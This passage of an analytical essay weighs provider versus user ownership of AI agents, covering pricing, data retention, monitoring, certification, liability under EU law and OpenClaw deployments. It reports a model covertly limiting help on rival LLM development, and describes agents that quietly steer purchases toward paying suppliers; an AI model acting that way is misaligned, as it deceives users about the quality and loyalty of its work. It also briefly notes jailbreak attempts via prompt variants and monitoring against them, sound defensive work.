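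Prices have so far moved in the customer's favor. Fable 5.1, released about two months after Fable 5 returned, kept the base price of $10 per million tokens read and $50 per million written. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reports that Anthropic also cut the price of reusing text the model had already processed by 75 percent. At base prices, one of the furniture maker's orders would have cost $6.00 with Fable 5.1 and $4.80 with Fable 5.2. This doesn't rule out hold-up later, because providers still competing for new customers have a strong reason to keep prices low for everyone.

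A provider can also reply that a better model is worth an occasional interruption. Suppose the rented agent is worth €200 a month more to the furniture maker than the best agent it could own, or €2,400 a year. If the firm loses the rented agent for 19 days but can switch at once to one as good as the best it could own, it loses about €127. If it has no substitute and its purchasing stops, at a cost of €300 a day, it loses €5,700. So the firm needs a working substitute more than it needs to own its main agent.

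### Whose interests the agent serves

An agent can also be available every day and still work partly for someone other than the user. In *Build Agent Advocates, Not Platform Agents*, Kapoor, Kolt and Lazar (2025) distinguish intermediaries who represent one side, such as lawyers, from those who go between two sides, such as matchmakers. Online platforms are the second kind, but they also set the rules and take a share. For example, eBay detects and blocks users' attempts to exchange contact details. Kapoor and colleagues expect the companies behind such platforms, and AI companies that want to become platforms, to build "platform agents" that serve the company. They argue for "agent advocates", which would act only for the user.

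Platforms already steer people toward some products, but agents could make steering more effective. An agent that handles someone's email, shopping and money has far more information about that person than a search engine does. The user also stops looking at alternatives. A guest who liked an Airbnb apartment can arrange the next stay directly with the owner, but someone who leaves all bookings to an agent may never think of it.

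Shahidi and colleagues see the same danger in "bowling-shoe" agents, which a platform lends to its visitors. Such an agent may favor the platform's own products or leave out offers from elsewhere. The researchers add that prices for agents stay low because anyone who has the software can copy an agent at almost no cost. Providers may therefore give agents away and earn their income from advertising, which would give them a reason to steer users. A shop that profits from nudges and puffery also has a reason to supply the agent itself, since a user's own agent would probably ignore them.

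Suppose the furniture maker buys €10,000 of timber a month, and its agent always picks a sawmill that charges 2 percent too much and pays the provider a 1 percent commission. The firm loses €200 a month and the provider earns €100. The log would show a fair comparison of three quotes, but not the cheaper sawmill that the agent never contacted.

The best-documented case of divided loyalty in a current model concerns AI research. When Anthropic launched Fable 5, it disclosed in the model's system card, a long technical document, that it would detect "requests targeting frontier LLM development" and "limit effectiveness" without telling the user, as Willison pointed out. A customer building a rival language model could get deliberately weaker help without knowing it. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic first defended the policy as a way to avoid speeding up those most willing to break its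 terms, then apologized for making "the wrong tradeoff". Within days it made the limits visible. Fable 5 now passes such requests to Opus 4.8, and customers who reach the model through their own software also receive a reason, according to Fortune.

Anthropic gave a safety reason for the limits and disclosed the policy, though few customers would have read far enough to find it. But the limits affected people who might compete with the company, and nothing in the answers would have revealed them. Developers had complained earlier in 2026 that unannounced changes had made Claude Code worse, so a customer who noticed poorer answers could not easily have told a deliberate limit from a bad update. None of this shows that a provider took money to steer purchases, and Kapoor and colleagues' evidence of such conduct comes from search engines, online shops and social networks.

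Providers have good reason not to take commissions on what a business customer's agent buys. A furniture maker that pays for every token is worth more to the provider than a small commission on timber, and it may leave if it discovers the commission. People who use a free agent have less protection, because advertisers may be paying for it. Shahidi and colleagues add that a platform's own agent is often faster, easier to set up and has better information about what the platform sells.

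User ownership would not guarantee loyalty either. Kapoor and colleagues admit that nobody has worked out how to make an agent reliably loyal, and that a company which builds agent advocates may later change its strategy. Licenses for open-weight models can forbid uses the developers dislike, and Chinese developers have to follow their government's rules on content. Kapoor and colleagues still call agent advocates a Pareto improvement on the default path, provided that good safety rules support them. That can't be literally true, because a Pareto improvement makes nobody worse off and they also expect platforms to lose business. It is easier to defend the narrower claim that a firm which can inspect its agent software and replace the model has a better chance of finding and removing a bias.

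### What the provider learns

Some misuse is visible only across many requests. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* gives the example of someone who sends hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden prompt, hoping that one will work. Catching this requires keeping the requests and examining them together. But the same records also show what the furniture maker pays for oak, which customers pay late and which sawmill it plans to drop. A private person's records may reveal an illness, a debt or a divorce.

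When Anthropic released Fable 5, it changed its terms for business customers with zero data retention agreements, under which the provider keeps no prompts or answers after processing a request. To use the better model, these customers had to give up some privacy by letting Anthropic keep both for 30 days. Older models stayed under the old terms, so nobody lost an existing service.

Terms still vary a lot between services. The table draws on Anthropic's *How long do you store my organization’s data?* and *Covered Models*, which lists the company's most capable models as of November 2026, and on OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026).

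| Service | Normal retention | Main exceptions |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, standard terms for business software | Up to 30 days | Flagged content up to 2 years, safety scores up to 7 years |
| Anthropic, most capable models | At least 30 days | Temporary zero retention for eligible businesses |
| OpenAI, zero retention for eligible businesses | None after each request | Images flagged as possible child sexual abuse |
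| Anthropic, consumer plans | Up to 30 days after the user deletes a chat | Up to 5 years, without identifying details, if the user allows training |

Anthropic's staff cannot read retained business conversations by default. A small group of approved reviewers can open those that its automated systems flag, and a tamper-proof log records each time they do. OpenAI has said it may send the most serious cases from private chats, such as threats to someone's life, to human reviewers.

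Even without a leak, Anthropic found that the 30-day retention rule made the model harder to use for many customers in regulated industries. Banks, law firms and hospitals often work under strict rules about who may see their data.

Anthropic and OpenAI both responded by separating custody of the records from the monitoring. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes a system that lets customers store the records in their own cloud accounts, under their own encryption keys. Anthropic's software scans the records for signs of serious misuse and sends any alerts to the customer's staff. Wells Fargo, one of the banks that helped design the system, said, "We keep custody of our data while Anthropic operates the detection." OpenAI's version, called Private Safety Processing, sends the full alert to the customer and only its category and severity to OpenAI.

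These systems change the comparison between provider and user ownership. Suppose monitoring is free, but the provider has to hold records whose exposure costs the furniture maker 7. Provider ownership then costs 2 + 7 = 9, compared with 8 for user ownership. If storing the records in the furniture maker's own account reduces the cost of exposure to 1, provider ownership costs 3 and is much the better choice. Monitoring can also protect the user. Anthropic reports that some misuse involves passwords or access keys stolen from business customers, which would be hard to detect without watching for unusual activity. A firm that runs its own agent has to watch for this itself.

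The provider's computers still have to read an order to process it, no matter who holds the encryption keys for the stored copy. The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention* notes that outsiders could not check OpenAI's central claim before OpenAI published the technical details. Anthropic also reserves the right to change or withdraw its temporary zero-retention option.

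Large companies benefit most from these arrangements. Anthropic consulted a quarter of the Fortune 100, and OpenAI's scheme excludes consumer ChatGPT plans. The furniture maker could store its 24 megabytes of monthly records for almost nothing, but it has no security team to investigate an alert and may not qualify for these schemes.

### When everyone fails together

When Anthropic suspended Fable 5, every customer lost it on the same evening, including those who bought it through Amazon, Google or Microsoft. Simultaneous failures can do more damage than the same number of separate ones, because people who would normally help each other are all in trouble at once.

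Suppose 5,000 firms own their purchasing agents, and each agent fails on two days a year, all on unrelated dates. On an average day, about 27 firms are without an agent. Their suppliers can take those orders by phone, so each failure costs a firm €100, or €1 million a year for all of them. If one provider instead runs all 5,000 agents and its service fails on one day a year, the suppliers can't answer 5,000 calls. That failure costs each firm €300, so the yearly total rises to €1.5 million even though each firm loses its agent half as often.

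The best argument for leaving control with the provider is that it can fix a flaw for every user at once. Anthropic needed less than three weeks to train a classifier that blocked the reported technique in over 99 percent of cases, and the new version then protected every user. If 5,000 firms ran their own copies of a flawed model, all the copies would share its flaws, each firm would have to install the fix, and some never would. But nobody could switch off all the copies with one order, and each firm could choose when to install an update.

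Using two providers helps much less if both can fail for the same reason. DW reported that the US government had also asked OpenAI to limit the release of its GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners. If two providers are each unavailable in 5 percent of months for unrelated reasons, both will be unavailable in 0.25 percent of months. If half of each provider's failures come from a shared cause, such as a government order, both will be unavailable in about 2.6 percent of months, roughly ten times as often.

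Customers can't easily estimate the risk from that shared cause. In October, Conner (2026) noted in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI* that the government had not published its framework for advanced models, so it was unclear which models the rules covered. For a firm outside the United States, an open-weight model on its own machine may be a better backup than a second American provider, even if it performs worse.

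### Protection without ownership

A firm can reduce all of these risks without owning its agent, but no single remedy covers them all.

| Remedy | Lost access or worse terms | Divided loyalty | Exposure | Shared failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Portability | Helps | Helps if the firm compares agents | Can make it worse | Helps if the backup is independent |
| Notice periods | Help, except with sudden legal orders | Help with announced changes | Give time to leave | Little help |
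| Escrow | Helps if the provider closes | Little help | No help | Little help |
| Competition | Helps if customers can switch | Helps if customers can detect it | Helps | Helps if customers spread out |

Portability means the firm can take its notes, test cases, settings and logs to another provider. Kapoor and colleagues want governments to apply existing data portability rules to agents from the start. They warn that an agent that has worked for someone for years has learned things about that person that would take a rival agent a long time to learn. The furniture maker can limit this problem by keeping its own written record of what it teaches the agent.

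A copy of the notes is useful only if another agent can work from them, and instructions written for one model may not work well for another. The firm could test this by having a second provider's agent redo ten recent orders each month, without actually placing them. At $4.80 an order, this costs $48 a month. The test could also reveal steering, because an agent that earns no commission may find the cheaper sawmill. However, the second provider would also learn about those ten orders, so keeping the option to switch can expose more of the firm's business.

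Notice periods give the firm time to use that backup. If the firm needs 20 days to move, 30 days' notice of a price increase or a model's retirement lets it avoid any interruption, but 10 days' notice leaves a 10-day gap. Notice can also cover changes in how the agent behaves, which would have ruled out Fable 5's hidden limits. OpenAI has promised customers time to plan for its new privacy system but hasn't said how many days. No notice clause would have delayed the order of June 12, because it took effect immediately and Anthropic had to comply.

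With escrow, a third party holds a copy of the software and releases it to customers if the provider goes out of business or ends the service. This would be hard to arrange for a leading model. The weights are among the provider's most valuable property, and 5,000 customers who received them would still need machines powerful enough to run them. Escrow might not have helped in June 2026, since the order required a license for any transfer of the models, even within the United States. It is more realistic for the agent software and the connections to suppliers, which the firm could then use with a different model.

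A contract can also forbid the provider from taking money from suppliers. An auditor can trace payments more easily than detect a slight bias in an agent's choices, so an enforceable contract can cover this cause of divided loyalty. The clause does not stop a provider from favoring its own products.

Competition between providers seems to have helped reduce users' exposure. On August 19, 2026, OpenAI announced that it planned to keep offering zero retention for its most advanced models. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) emphasized the contrast with Anthropic, which still required 30 days of records. Within two weeks, Anthropic announced its own system and the temporary zero-retention option. CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* attributes the change to complaints from business customers.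 Anthropic had worked on the system with more than 100 of them, so it had probably begun before OpenAI's announcement. Still, providers have more reason to act on complaints when customers can switch to a rival.

The furniture maker has far less influence than Wells Fargo. It benefits from competition if providers offer the same terms to everyone, as they usually do with prices, but not if they reserve the best privacy terms for large customers. It also needs to be able to switch providers. A provider has to offer good terms to attract new customers, but it can treat existing ones worse if their notes and records work only with its agent.

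## Monitoring, certification and liability without provider ownership

The earlier monitoring example left the bargaining costs of user ownership at 8, but the same tool could lower them by helping to settle disputes between the furniture maker and the provider. Suppose the furniture maker owns its agent and shares the log with the provider. The provider wants to move large jobs to nighttime, and the furniture maker demands a discount because urgent orders might arrive late. The log shows that only three of last month's orders were urgent. If their contract ties the discount to the number of urgent orders, they have little to argue about.

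If records like these cut bargaining costs from 8 to 1, user ownership costs 1 + c, where c is the price of the tool. Provider ownership always costs more, at 2 + c. If the tool costs more than 7, the user does better without it. User ownership then costs 8, which is still less than provider ownership.

But the log has to remove more than 6 of the 8 in bargaining costs. If it only lowers them to 5, provider ownership is again cheaper whenever the tool costs less than 6. Some disputes don't depend on anything a log could show, such as when the furniture maker refuses an update because it doesn't trust the provider's testing. The provider, or somebody both sides trust, also needs access to the log, which exposes some of the furniture maker's business. Nobody appears to have measured how much logs reduce disputes between customers and providers over AI agents.

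### Damage to other people

So far in this example, the furniture maker and the provider bear all the costs, but an agent can also waste a sawmill's time, leak a customer's address or help its user attack a stranger. With a tool that costs 3, user ownership costs the two of them 4 and provider ownership costs them 5. Suppose the agent does 5 worth of damage to outsiders under user ownership, but only 3 under provider ownership, because the provider spots the same abuse across many customers and stops it. The total cost is then 9 under user ownership and 8 under provider ownership. The furniture maker and the provider would still choose user ownership, because it saves them 1 and outsiders bear the extra 2 in damage.

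The opposite mistake is also possible. A provider that charges by the token earns more when its agents send more inquiries, so it may allow pointless ones that a user who owned the agent would have no reason to send.

For provider control to protect outsiders, the provider must also know who its customers are. An attacker who can't open an account could run an open-weight model, which no provider can cut off, or buy access to a hosted model from an account holder. The provider can close a resold account, but it may first have to notice that someone other than the account holder is using it.

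### Who decides whether an agent may use an account

The varnish supplier that bars automated orders from its web shop is also an outsider, but it has a veto. In *Delegation Rights*, Zhang and Xu ask who should hold that veto. Their model has a user, a company that supplies the agent, and a platform. The platform is the site where the user has an account, not the company that supplies the AI model.

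Zhang and Xu define a delegation right narrowly. The agent would act in the furniture maker's name and could do only what the furniture maker may already do by hand, and the furniture maker could withdraw the right at any time. The right would not allow the agent to bypass security checks, exceed request limits or copy the supplier's whole catalog.

Two disputes motivate the paper. In one, between Amazon and the AI company Perplexity, an agent shops for a customer. This can save the customer a lot of searching, but the agent may skip the platform's advertisements, add to the load on its servers and make fraud harder to detect. In the other, between the Chinese messaging service WeChat and the AI assistant Doubao, the agent works inside a user's messages. Those messages also belong to the people on the other end, who never agreed to let an agent read them. Zhang and Xu treat each dispute as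 a type of case and don't judge who was legally right.

The paper compares three rules for which agents a platform must accept. Under platform control, the platform can refuse any agent. Under user control, it has to accept any agent that the user authorizes. Under certified delegation, it has to accept agents that meet a published safety standard and may refuse the rest.

As in Brynjolfsson and Hitzig's café model, each party receives its average contribution. For the furniture maker, this works out as:

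return on effort = ⅓ × (what it adds with everyone) + ⅙ × (what it adds with the platform alone) + ⅙ × (what it adds with the agent supplier alone)

Suppose the furniture maker can spend a day teaching the agent to use the varnish shop. This adds €60 if all three parties cooperate and €36 if the firm orders by hand. If the platform can block the agent, the last part of the formula is zero, and the firm's return is 20 + 6 = €26. If the user has a right to delegate, the firm and the agent supplier could gain €15 from the training without the platform's help, which raises the firm's return by €2.50 to €28.50. If the day's work costs the firm €27, it is therefore worth doing only with the right to delegate.

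So a right to delegate encourages investment, but only a little in this example. The work is worth €60 to the three of them together, and the furniture maker gets less than half of that under either rule. The right is worth more when an agent can manage well without the platform's cooperation.

Safety has a similar problem. Zhang and Xu subtract the damage an agent does from the value that all three parties share, so the agent supplier bears only a third of it. A safeguard that costs €40 and prevents €90 of damage saves the supplier €30, so the supplier doesn't build it.

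However, the supplier bears the same third under platform control. In the basic model, the parties always reach a deal, so the agent gets access to the account no matter who holds the veto. The model also treats capability and safety as one investment. User control encourages that investment, so it makes agents slightly safer in the model. To map where platform control does better, Zhang and Xu add an assumption that only 15 percent of the agent supplier's investment goes into security under user control. This may be realistic, but the model does not derive it.

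### How a certificate changes the bargain

Certified delegation makes meeting a safety standard a condition of access. Suppose an agent would do €120 of damage a month without any safety work, and s units of work reduce that to €120 ÷ (1 + s). If the standard allows at most €30 of damage a month, the supplier has to do at least 3 units of work. An agent whose supplier has done less can be refused access.

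The certifier can't measure the risk exactly. If its errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of €5 and it wants to be 95 percent sure that an agent passes, the agent has to bring the damage down to about €21.80. That takes 4.5 units of work instead of 3. If better monitoring reduces the standard deviation to €1, the agent needs only about 3.2 units. Better monitoring can therefore reduce the work needed to open accounts to safe agents, whoever owns them.

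Zhang and Xu also ran simulations, using illustrative numbers rather than estimates from a real platform. Compared with the best possible outcome, platform control lost 19.5 percent of the value, user control 17.5 percent and certified delegation 9.5 percent. User control already includes the right of access, so most of certified delegation's improvement over platform control must come from the safety requirement. In the model, safety work also makes the agent better at its job, so a requirement that only produced paperwork would do much less good.

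The right of access may also be too small a reward for meeting the standard. In the model, its direct value to the agent supplier is a sixth of the value the user and the supplier could achieve without the platform. If they could achieve €60 a month, access is worth €10 a month to the supplier. Zhang and Xu therefore suggest that suppliers may need subsidies, lower access fees or reduced liability to persuade them to meet the best standard.

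The varnish supplier knows its own shop best, but if it ran the tests, it might fail every agent that compares its prices with a rival's. A government office would have less of a conflict of interest but might take a year to update a test that attackers can get around in a week. Zhang and Xu lean toward independent certifiers under public supervision when platforms compete with agent suppliers. They would have the certifiers approve each task separately, so an agent approved to compare varnishes would need another approval to buy them. A platform could still suspend a certified agent in an emergency, but would have to record its reasons and allow an appeal.

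An agent can be certified without the provider owning it. But the certificate covers only the version that the certifier tested, and a furniture maker that owns its agent can change it the next day.

### Checking a machine that someone else owns

An identifier lets the varnish supplier know whose agent it is dealing with. One method uses a pair of digital keys. A registry signs a certificate that links the furniture maker to a public key, and the agent signs each order with the matching private key, which it keeps secret. Anyone can use the public key to check that the order was signed with the private key. But a thief who copies the private key can also sign orders, and the signature doesn't show what software produced the order.

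Hadfield and Koh compare this missing infrastructure to the registration of people and companies. A company has to register before it can sue or be sued, which is partly why others are willing to sign contracts with it. They also suggest licenses, like those for human professionals, for agents that work in law, finance or critical infrastructure.

A tamper-evident log shows whether somebody has changed the record of the agent's actions. Each entry contains a short digital fingerprint of the one before it, so changing the entry for Monday's order alters every later fingerprint. If the furniture maker sends the latest fingerprint to an outside party each night, it can't rewrite Monday's entry on Thursday without being detected. The log doesn't show orders that the agent placed from another machine or never recorded.

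Complete records can also be unfair. Hadfield and Koh ask whether an agent that once broke a contract by accident should be blacklisted forever. They add that erasing some records may be useful, because otherwise everybody may choose the few agents with long, favorable histories.

Remote attestation lets the varnish supplier check whether the furniture maker has changed its agent since it was certified. A special chip in the furniture maker's machine takes a fingerprint of the software as it loads and signs the fingerprint with a key that the chip's manufacturer built in. The supplier can compare this fingerprint with the one from the certified version. The furniture maker keeps control of its machine and can still change the software, but it can't pass the changed version off as the certified one.

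The fingerprint proves which program the machine loaded, but not that the program is safe. Unless the fingerprint also covers the agent's instructions and notes, the furniture maker could run certified software and tell it to flood a rival's suppliers with inquiries. Everyone also has to trust the chip's manufacturer and hope that nobody has bypassed the chip by tampering with the hardware. If the agent software calls a model on a provider's machine, that machine needs its own attestation.

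Auditors can check things that a fingerprint doesn't show, such as whether an agent favors certain suppliers. They can test it on invented orders, read samples of its log and interview the people who use it. Hadfield and Koh point out that regulators can assess a car by testing the finished product, while a proper assessment of an advanced AI model also requires access to its data and training. The developer controls that access, and Hadfield and Koh warn that AI companies might manipulate what they share, as banks have gamed their stress tests. An auditor may therefore learn more about the furniture maker's use of a model than about the model itself.

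Insurers can give users who couldn't cover the damage a financial reason to invest in safety. soniafpearson's *Capitalizing Untethered AI Agents* describes what the legal scholar Steven Shavell called the judgment-proof problem, in which liability deters people only up to the value of what a court can take from them. Suppose the furniture maker has €200,000 in assets, and its agent has a 1 percent chance each year of doing €1 million of damage. The expected damage is €10,000 a year, but the firm's own expected loss is only €2,000. A safeguard that costs €1,500 and halves the risk would prevent €5,000 of expected damage but save the firm only €1,000, so the firm doesn't buy it.

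If the firm has to insure the whole €1 million, and the premium equals the expected damage, the safeguard cuts its premium from €10,000 to €5,000, so the firm now buys it. This works only if the insurer can check that the safeguard stays switched on, for example from a log or an attestation. A large provider could pay the €1 million itself, so it has a reason to buy the safeguard even without insurance. That is an advantage of provider control, but compulsory insurance could give users much the same incentive.

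An insurer's premium doesn't prove that an agent is safe. Insurers have few past claims to estimate the risk from, and one flaw in a popular model could produce thousands of claims on the same day. Zhang and Xu also suggest bonds, which an agent supplier would deposit in advance and lose if it broke the rules.

### Agents without an owner

All these methods need a person or company to answer for the agent. soniafpearson's essay on untethered agents lists ways this can fail. Somebody may set an agent free on purpose, or die while it is still running. The operator may be in North Korea or behind a shell company with no money. An agent may start other agents, which start more, until nobody can trace the last one back to the first. The essay's example is OpenClaw, open-source software for running an agent on one's own machine with any model. Thousands of people have set such agents free, mostly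 with the same settings, so it may be a matter of luck whose agent does the damage.

The essay proposes requiring a registered identity to rent computing power. The economist Shruti Rajagopalan compares an unregistered agent to a ship without a flag, which others may refuse to serve. But somebody with their own hardware or a stolen identity could get around the rule, and the essay concedes that it would mostly catch agents that were already fairly law-abiding. It would still make it harder for other agents to operate, since an agent can't run without a computer.

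Another response is to give the agent a new owner. Fagan (2026), in *Autonomous AI and Ownership Rules*, imagines a program that prepares simple tax returns, collects its fees and pays for its own servers after all record of its owner has disappeared. Because nobody pays tax on its income, it can undercut programs that have owners. Fagan would apply two old rules of property law. If an agent can be traced to its creator, the creator owns it, much as the owner of a cow owns the calf. If it can't be traced but runs on a private server, the server's owner would likewise own it. If it runs on a cloud company's servers, the first person to access it and take custody would own it. Governments or charities could offer a bounty for agents that aren't otherwise worth capturing.

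This would give future victims somebody to sue, but it wouldn't compensate people the agent had already harmed unless the new owner also took over its debts. It could also reward people for breaking into agents whose owners are merely hard to find. And a new owner who can't understand or change the agent may not be able to make it safer.

### Duties under European law

The European Union's AI Act assigns duties according to what people do with a system, not who owns it. A provider develops an AI system, or has one developed, and then sells it or puts it into service under its own name, according to the definitions in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 26*. A deployer uses a system "under its authority" for non-private purposes, as the Act is quoted in Springlex's *Article 26 Obligations of deployers of high-risk AI systems*. A furniture maker that rents an agent is a deployer, and one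 that builds an agent for itself can be both a provider and a deployer.

The heaviest duties apply to high-risk systems. An agent that buys varnish probably isn't one, but an agent that sorts the furniture maker's job applications generally would be. Under the European Commission's *Article 26*, deployers of such systems must follow the provider's instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system, and monitor how it works. If they have reason to think it is dangerous, they must tell the provider and the authorities and stop using it. They must also keep its logs for at least six months, but only "to the extent such logs are under their control". Eduverse's *Obligations of providers and deployers* shows that the provider's duty has a similar limit, so each has to keep only the logs it controls.

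These rules don't apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* amended the Act in July 2026, and the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* now gives start dates of December 2, 2027, for high-risk uses such as recruitment, and August 2, 2028, for AI built into regulated products. The rules for general-purpose models and the transparency rules already apply, so an agent that writes to a sawmill's staff may have to disclose that it is an AI system, but not whom it works for.

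The Act requires providers to design ways for people to oversee a high-risk system, but *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) argues that deployers have only minimal duties to put them into practice. That may be slightly too harsh, since Article 26 requires deployers to assign oversight to trained people with the authority to act. But deployers can decide how those people do the job, so a bookkeeper who spends an hour a week on oversight might formally meet the requirement.

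The Act's form of certification is also weaker than the one Zhang and Xu have in mind. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) explains that providers will assess most stand-alone high-risk systems themselves, and that only biometric systems require outside assessment. Passing the assessment lets a provider sell its agent, but doesn't give the agent a right to enter a supplier's web shop.

### Liability follows the power to update

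The EU's new product liability rules focus more on control. *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 on liability for defective products* (2024) makes manufacturers pay for damage from defective products even if they weren't careless. It applies to products that reach the market or enter service after December 8, 2026. According to its recitals, or explanatory notes, software counts as a product even when customers use it through the cloud, and providers of AI systems count as manufacturers.

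Normally, a manufacturer can escape liability by proving that the defect probably arose after the product went on sale. It loses this defense if the defect comes from software, an update or a missing safety update within its control. A manufacturer has control if it can supply updates, itself or through somebody else. The definition doesn't mention monitoring. A provider that runs an agent on its own machines can update it, so it remains responsible for new defects as long as it runs the agent.

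The liability of an open-weight model's developer is less certain. The developer can publish a better version but can't install it on the furniture maker's machine, and courts will have to decide whether that counts as being able to supply updates. The directive doesn't cover free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity, but a company that builds such software into a commercial product is liable for the software's defects.

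Ownership can also turn a user into a manufacturer. The directive includes people who make a product for their own use, and people who substantially modify one outside the original manufacturer's control and then put it into service. For a high-risk agent, the roles under both laws would probably look like this:

| Role | Provider-operated agent | User-owned agent |
|---|---|---|
| Provider under the AI Act | Company that sells the agent | Firm, if it built the agent |
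| Deployer under the AI Act | Firm | Firm |
| Keeper of the logs | Whoever controls them | Firm |
| Manufacturer under the directive | Company that sells the agent | Firm, if it built or substantially modified the agent |
| Party able to install updates | Company that sells the agent | Firm |

The directive would still do little for most of the outsiders in the furniture maker's case. Only individuals can claim, and only for death, injury, damage to property that isn't purely professional, or the loss of data they don't use for work. Someone whose family photographs are deleted by a defective agent may have a claim if there is no backup. A sawmill that wastes a week answering pointless inquiries has no claim under it, and neither does a furniture maker whose agent orders ten times too much timber, so both have to rely on contracts or national law.

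That law is unsettled. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) reports that by mid-2026 no major jurisdiction had passed legislation directly addressing liability for autonomous agents' actions. It advises engineers to assume that the deployer will be liable unless a contract provides otherwise. A contract can settle who ultimately pays, but under the directive it can't remove an injured person's claim against the manufacturer.

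### Does watching create liability?

Under the directive, a provider can't avoid being treated as a manufacturer by refusing to look at its logs, because the test is whether it can update the agent. Watching the agent doesn't make an outside auditor a manufacturer if the auditor can't change it. Zhang and Xu propose instead that responsibility should fall on whoever is best placed to prevent, monitor or control a risk. If courts followed that principle, a company might become liable just because it could monitor its agents, which could give it a reason to build agents it can't monitor.

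Knowing about a problem can also create duties. Under the AI Act, a deployer that has reason to think a high-risk system is dangerous has to stop using it. A furniture maker without a security team might prefer not to receive alerts that it can't investigate but would have to act on. Trucking companies faced a similar problem when electronic monitoring could have strengthened drivers' claims to be employees.

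Logs also help victims prove their case. Suppose an agent does €1,000 of damage to outsiders each month, and monitoring costs €100 and prevents €600 of it. Without a log, the victims can prove only a fifth of their losses, so the provider pays €200. With a log, they can prove all of the remaining €400, so the provider pays that plus €100 for monitoring. Monitoring cuts the total cost from €1,000 to €500 but raises the provider's share from €200 to €500, so the provider would rather not monitor.

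The provider would choose to monitor if victims could recover more than half of their losses without a log. The directive makes it easier to recover losses without one. A court can order a company to disclose evidence once a claimant has made a plausible case, and if the company doesn't comply, the court presumes that the product was defective unless the company proves otherwise.

But a company only has to disclose evidence it has. If it never kept a log, the claimant must rely on another rule, which lets a court presume a defect or its link to the damage when the technology makes proof excessively difficult. The claimant still has to show that the defect or the link is likely, which may be hard without a record of what the agent did. From December 2027, the AI Act's duty to keep logs for high-risk systems should remove much of the temptation to keep none. That duty probably wouldn't cover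 the furniture maker's purchasing agent, so the furniture maker's suppliers or insurer would have to insist on a log.

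## How agents are deployed in 2026

If the trucking argument holds for AI agents, provider operation should have grown most in the types of work where monitoring improved most. Suppose providers ran 70 percent of purchasing agents and 70 percent of drafting agents in 2025. A new tool then made careless purchasing easy to detect but did nothing for drafting. If purchasing rose to 85 percent and drafting to 80, the extra 5 points would support the prediction, but if both rose to 80 percent, the tool probably had little to do with the increase.

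Nobody appears to publish figures on how well anyone can monitor agents' work. The available data cover which models people use and sometimes who runs them.

### Agents that the provider runs

OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent is a clear example of an agent run by its provider. According to Staufer and colleagues, it works on a virtual computer that OpenAI hosts, with its own browser and a command line that has limited network access. It asks the user before sensitive steps such as paying at a checkout. OpenAI also adds a digital signature to the agent's web requests, so a seller can check that an order came from ChatGPT Agent. No other agent in the index signed its requests.

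In other products, two companies share the provider's role. HubSpot, which sells marketing and sales software, lets businesses build agents by filling in templates. The agents run on OpenAI models that HubSpot selects automatically. Staufer and colleagues point out that the platform can't foresee every use of such an agent, while the business that deploys it can't inspect how the model works. So having the provider operate an agent doesn't always give one company all the useful information.

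Users can often see less than the provider can. Ten of the 30 products in the index show a detailed record of the agent's actions and reasoning, and six show only a summary of the reasoning. Twelve offer no way to monitor usage, or only tell users when they reach a limit.

The index describes products as of the end of 2025 and excludes any that required software engineering to set up. It therefore contains little information about agents that firms build for themselves, and its count of 23 fully closed products does not measure market share.

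### OpenClaw with a provider's model

OpenClaw is open-source agent software that people run on their own machines. Its central program, the Gateway, holds the user's passwords, settings and connections to messaging services, according to OpenClaw's *The trust boundary*. OpenClaw treats anyone who can change the Gateway's files as a trusted operator, so whoever controls the machine largely controls the agent.

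OpenClaw's slogan is "your agent, your machine, your rules", but the model the agent uses often belongs to someone else. If the furniture maker connected OpenClaw to Claude, its supplier passwords and order history would stay on the office computer. Anthropic would still receive the text the software sent to the model at each step and could refuse further requests.

The provider can supply the agent software too. OpenClaw offers plugins that run OpenAI's Codex or Anthropic's Claude Code because, according to the project, AI companies increasingly train their models inside their own agent software. With these plugins, OpenClaw keeps the message channels, rules and stored records, while the provider's software controls how the model is called and how its commands are carried out. A user who wants the model to work as its developer intended may therefore give up another layer of control.

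A nonprofit foundation runs OpenClaw on donations and sells nothing. By default, an installed copy contacts the foundation only to check for a new version, and users can turn that off. OpenClaw contrasts this with Hermes Agent, a competing program from the venture-funded company Nous Research, which sells subscriptions for $20 to $200 a month. Hermes sends no usage data when people host it themselves, but the subscription service collects prompts and outputs unless users turn on a privacy mode. This comparison comes from a competitor, and some of OpenClaw's donors also have a commercial interest in its success. OpenAI, Microsoft and Nvidia can sell more models, computing or chips if free agent software becomes popular.

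Users also have to set up much of their own protection. OpenClaw can confine an agent's commands to an isolated environment and require approval for risky ones, but both features are off by default. The model's provider may notice a suspicious request, but it can't see everything that happens on the user's machine.

### Agents that run entirely on the user's machine

The furniture maker could replace Claude with an open-weight model on its own computer. NVIDIA publishes instructions for running OpenClaw this way, and says no data leaves the machine unless the user adds an outside service. Files and prompts given to hosted products such as ChatGPT Work and Microsoft Copilot pass through other companies' servers, as TechRadar's *How to self-host your own AI agent* points out.

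OpenClaw's *Local models* explains that the software can now choose, download and start a suitable model automatically. The smallest option needs about 8 gigabytes of memory, which many laptops have. But a model that can answer a short question may fail at an agent's work, because the agent's instructions, tools and history take up much more space than the question does. Local models also lack the safety filters that hosted providers add, so a furniture maker that runs one has full control but must itself protect the agent from malicious web pages.

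Many users may prefer to combine hosted and local models. OpenClaw can use a hosted model and switch to a local one when the provider returns an error, which would have kept an agent running when Anthropic withdrew Fable 5. It can also use a local model with a hosted one as the backup. In that case, a fault in the furniture maker's own computer could cause OpenClaw to send a confidential order to a provider without anyone in the office deciding to.

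ChatGPT Agent is a provider-operated deployment, and OpenClaw with a local model is a user-owned agent. OpenClaw with a hosted model is between the two, because the provider keeps the weights and the machine that runs them, and sometimes also supplies the agent software.

### What the usage figures count

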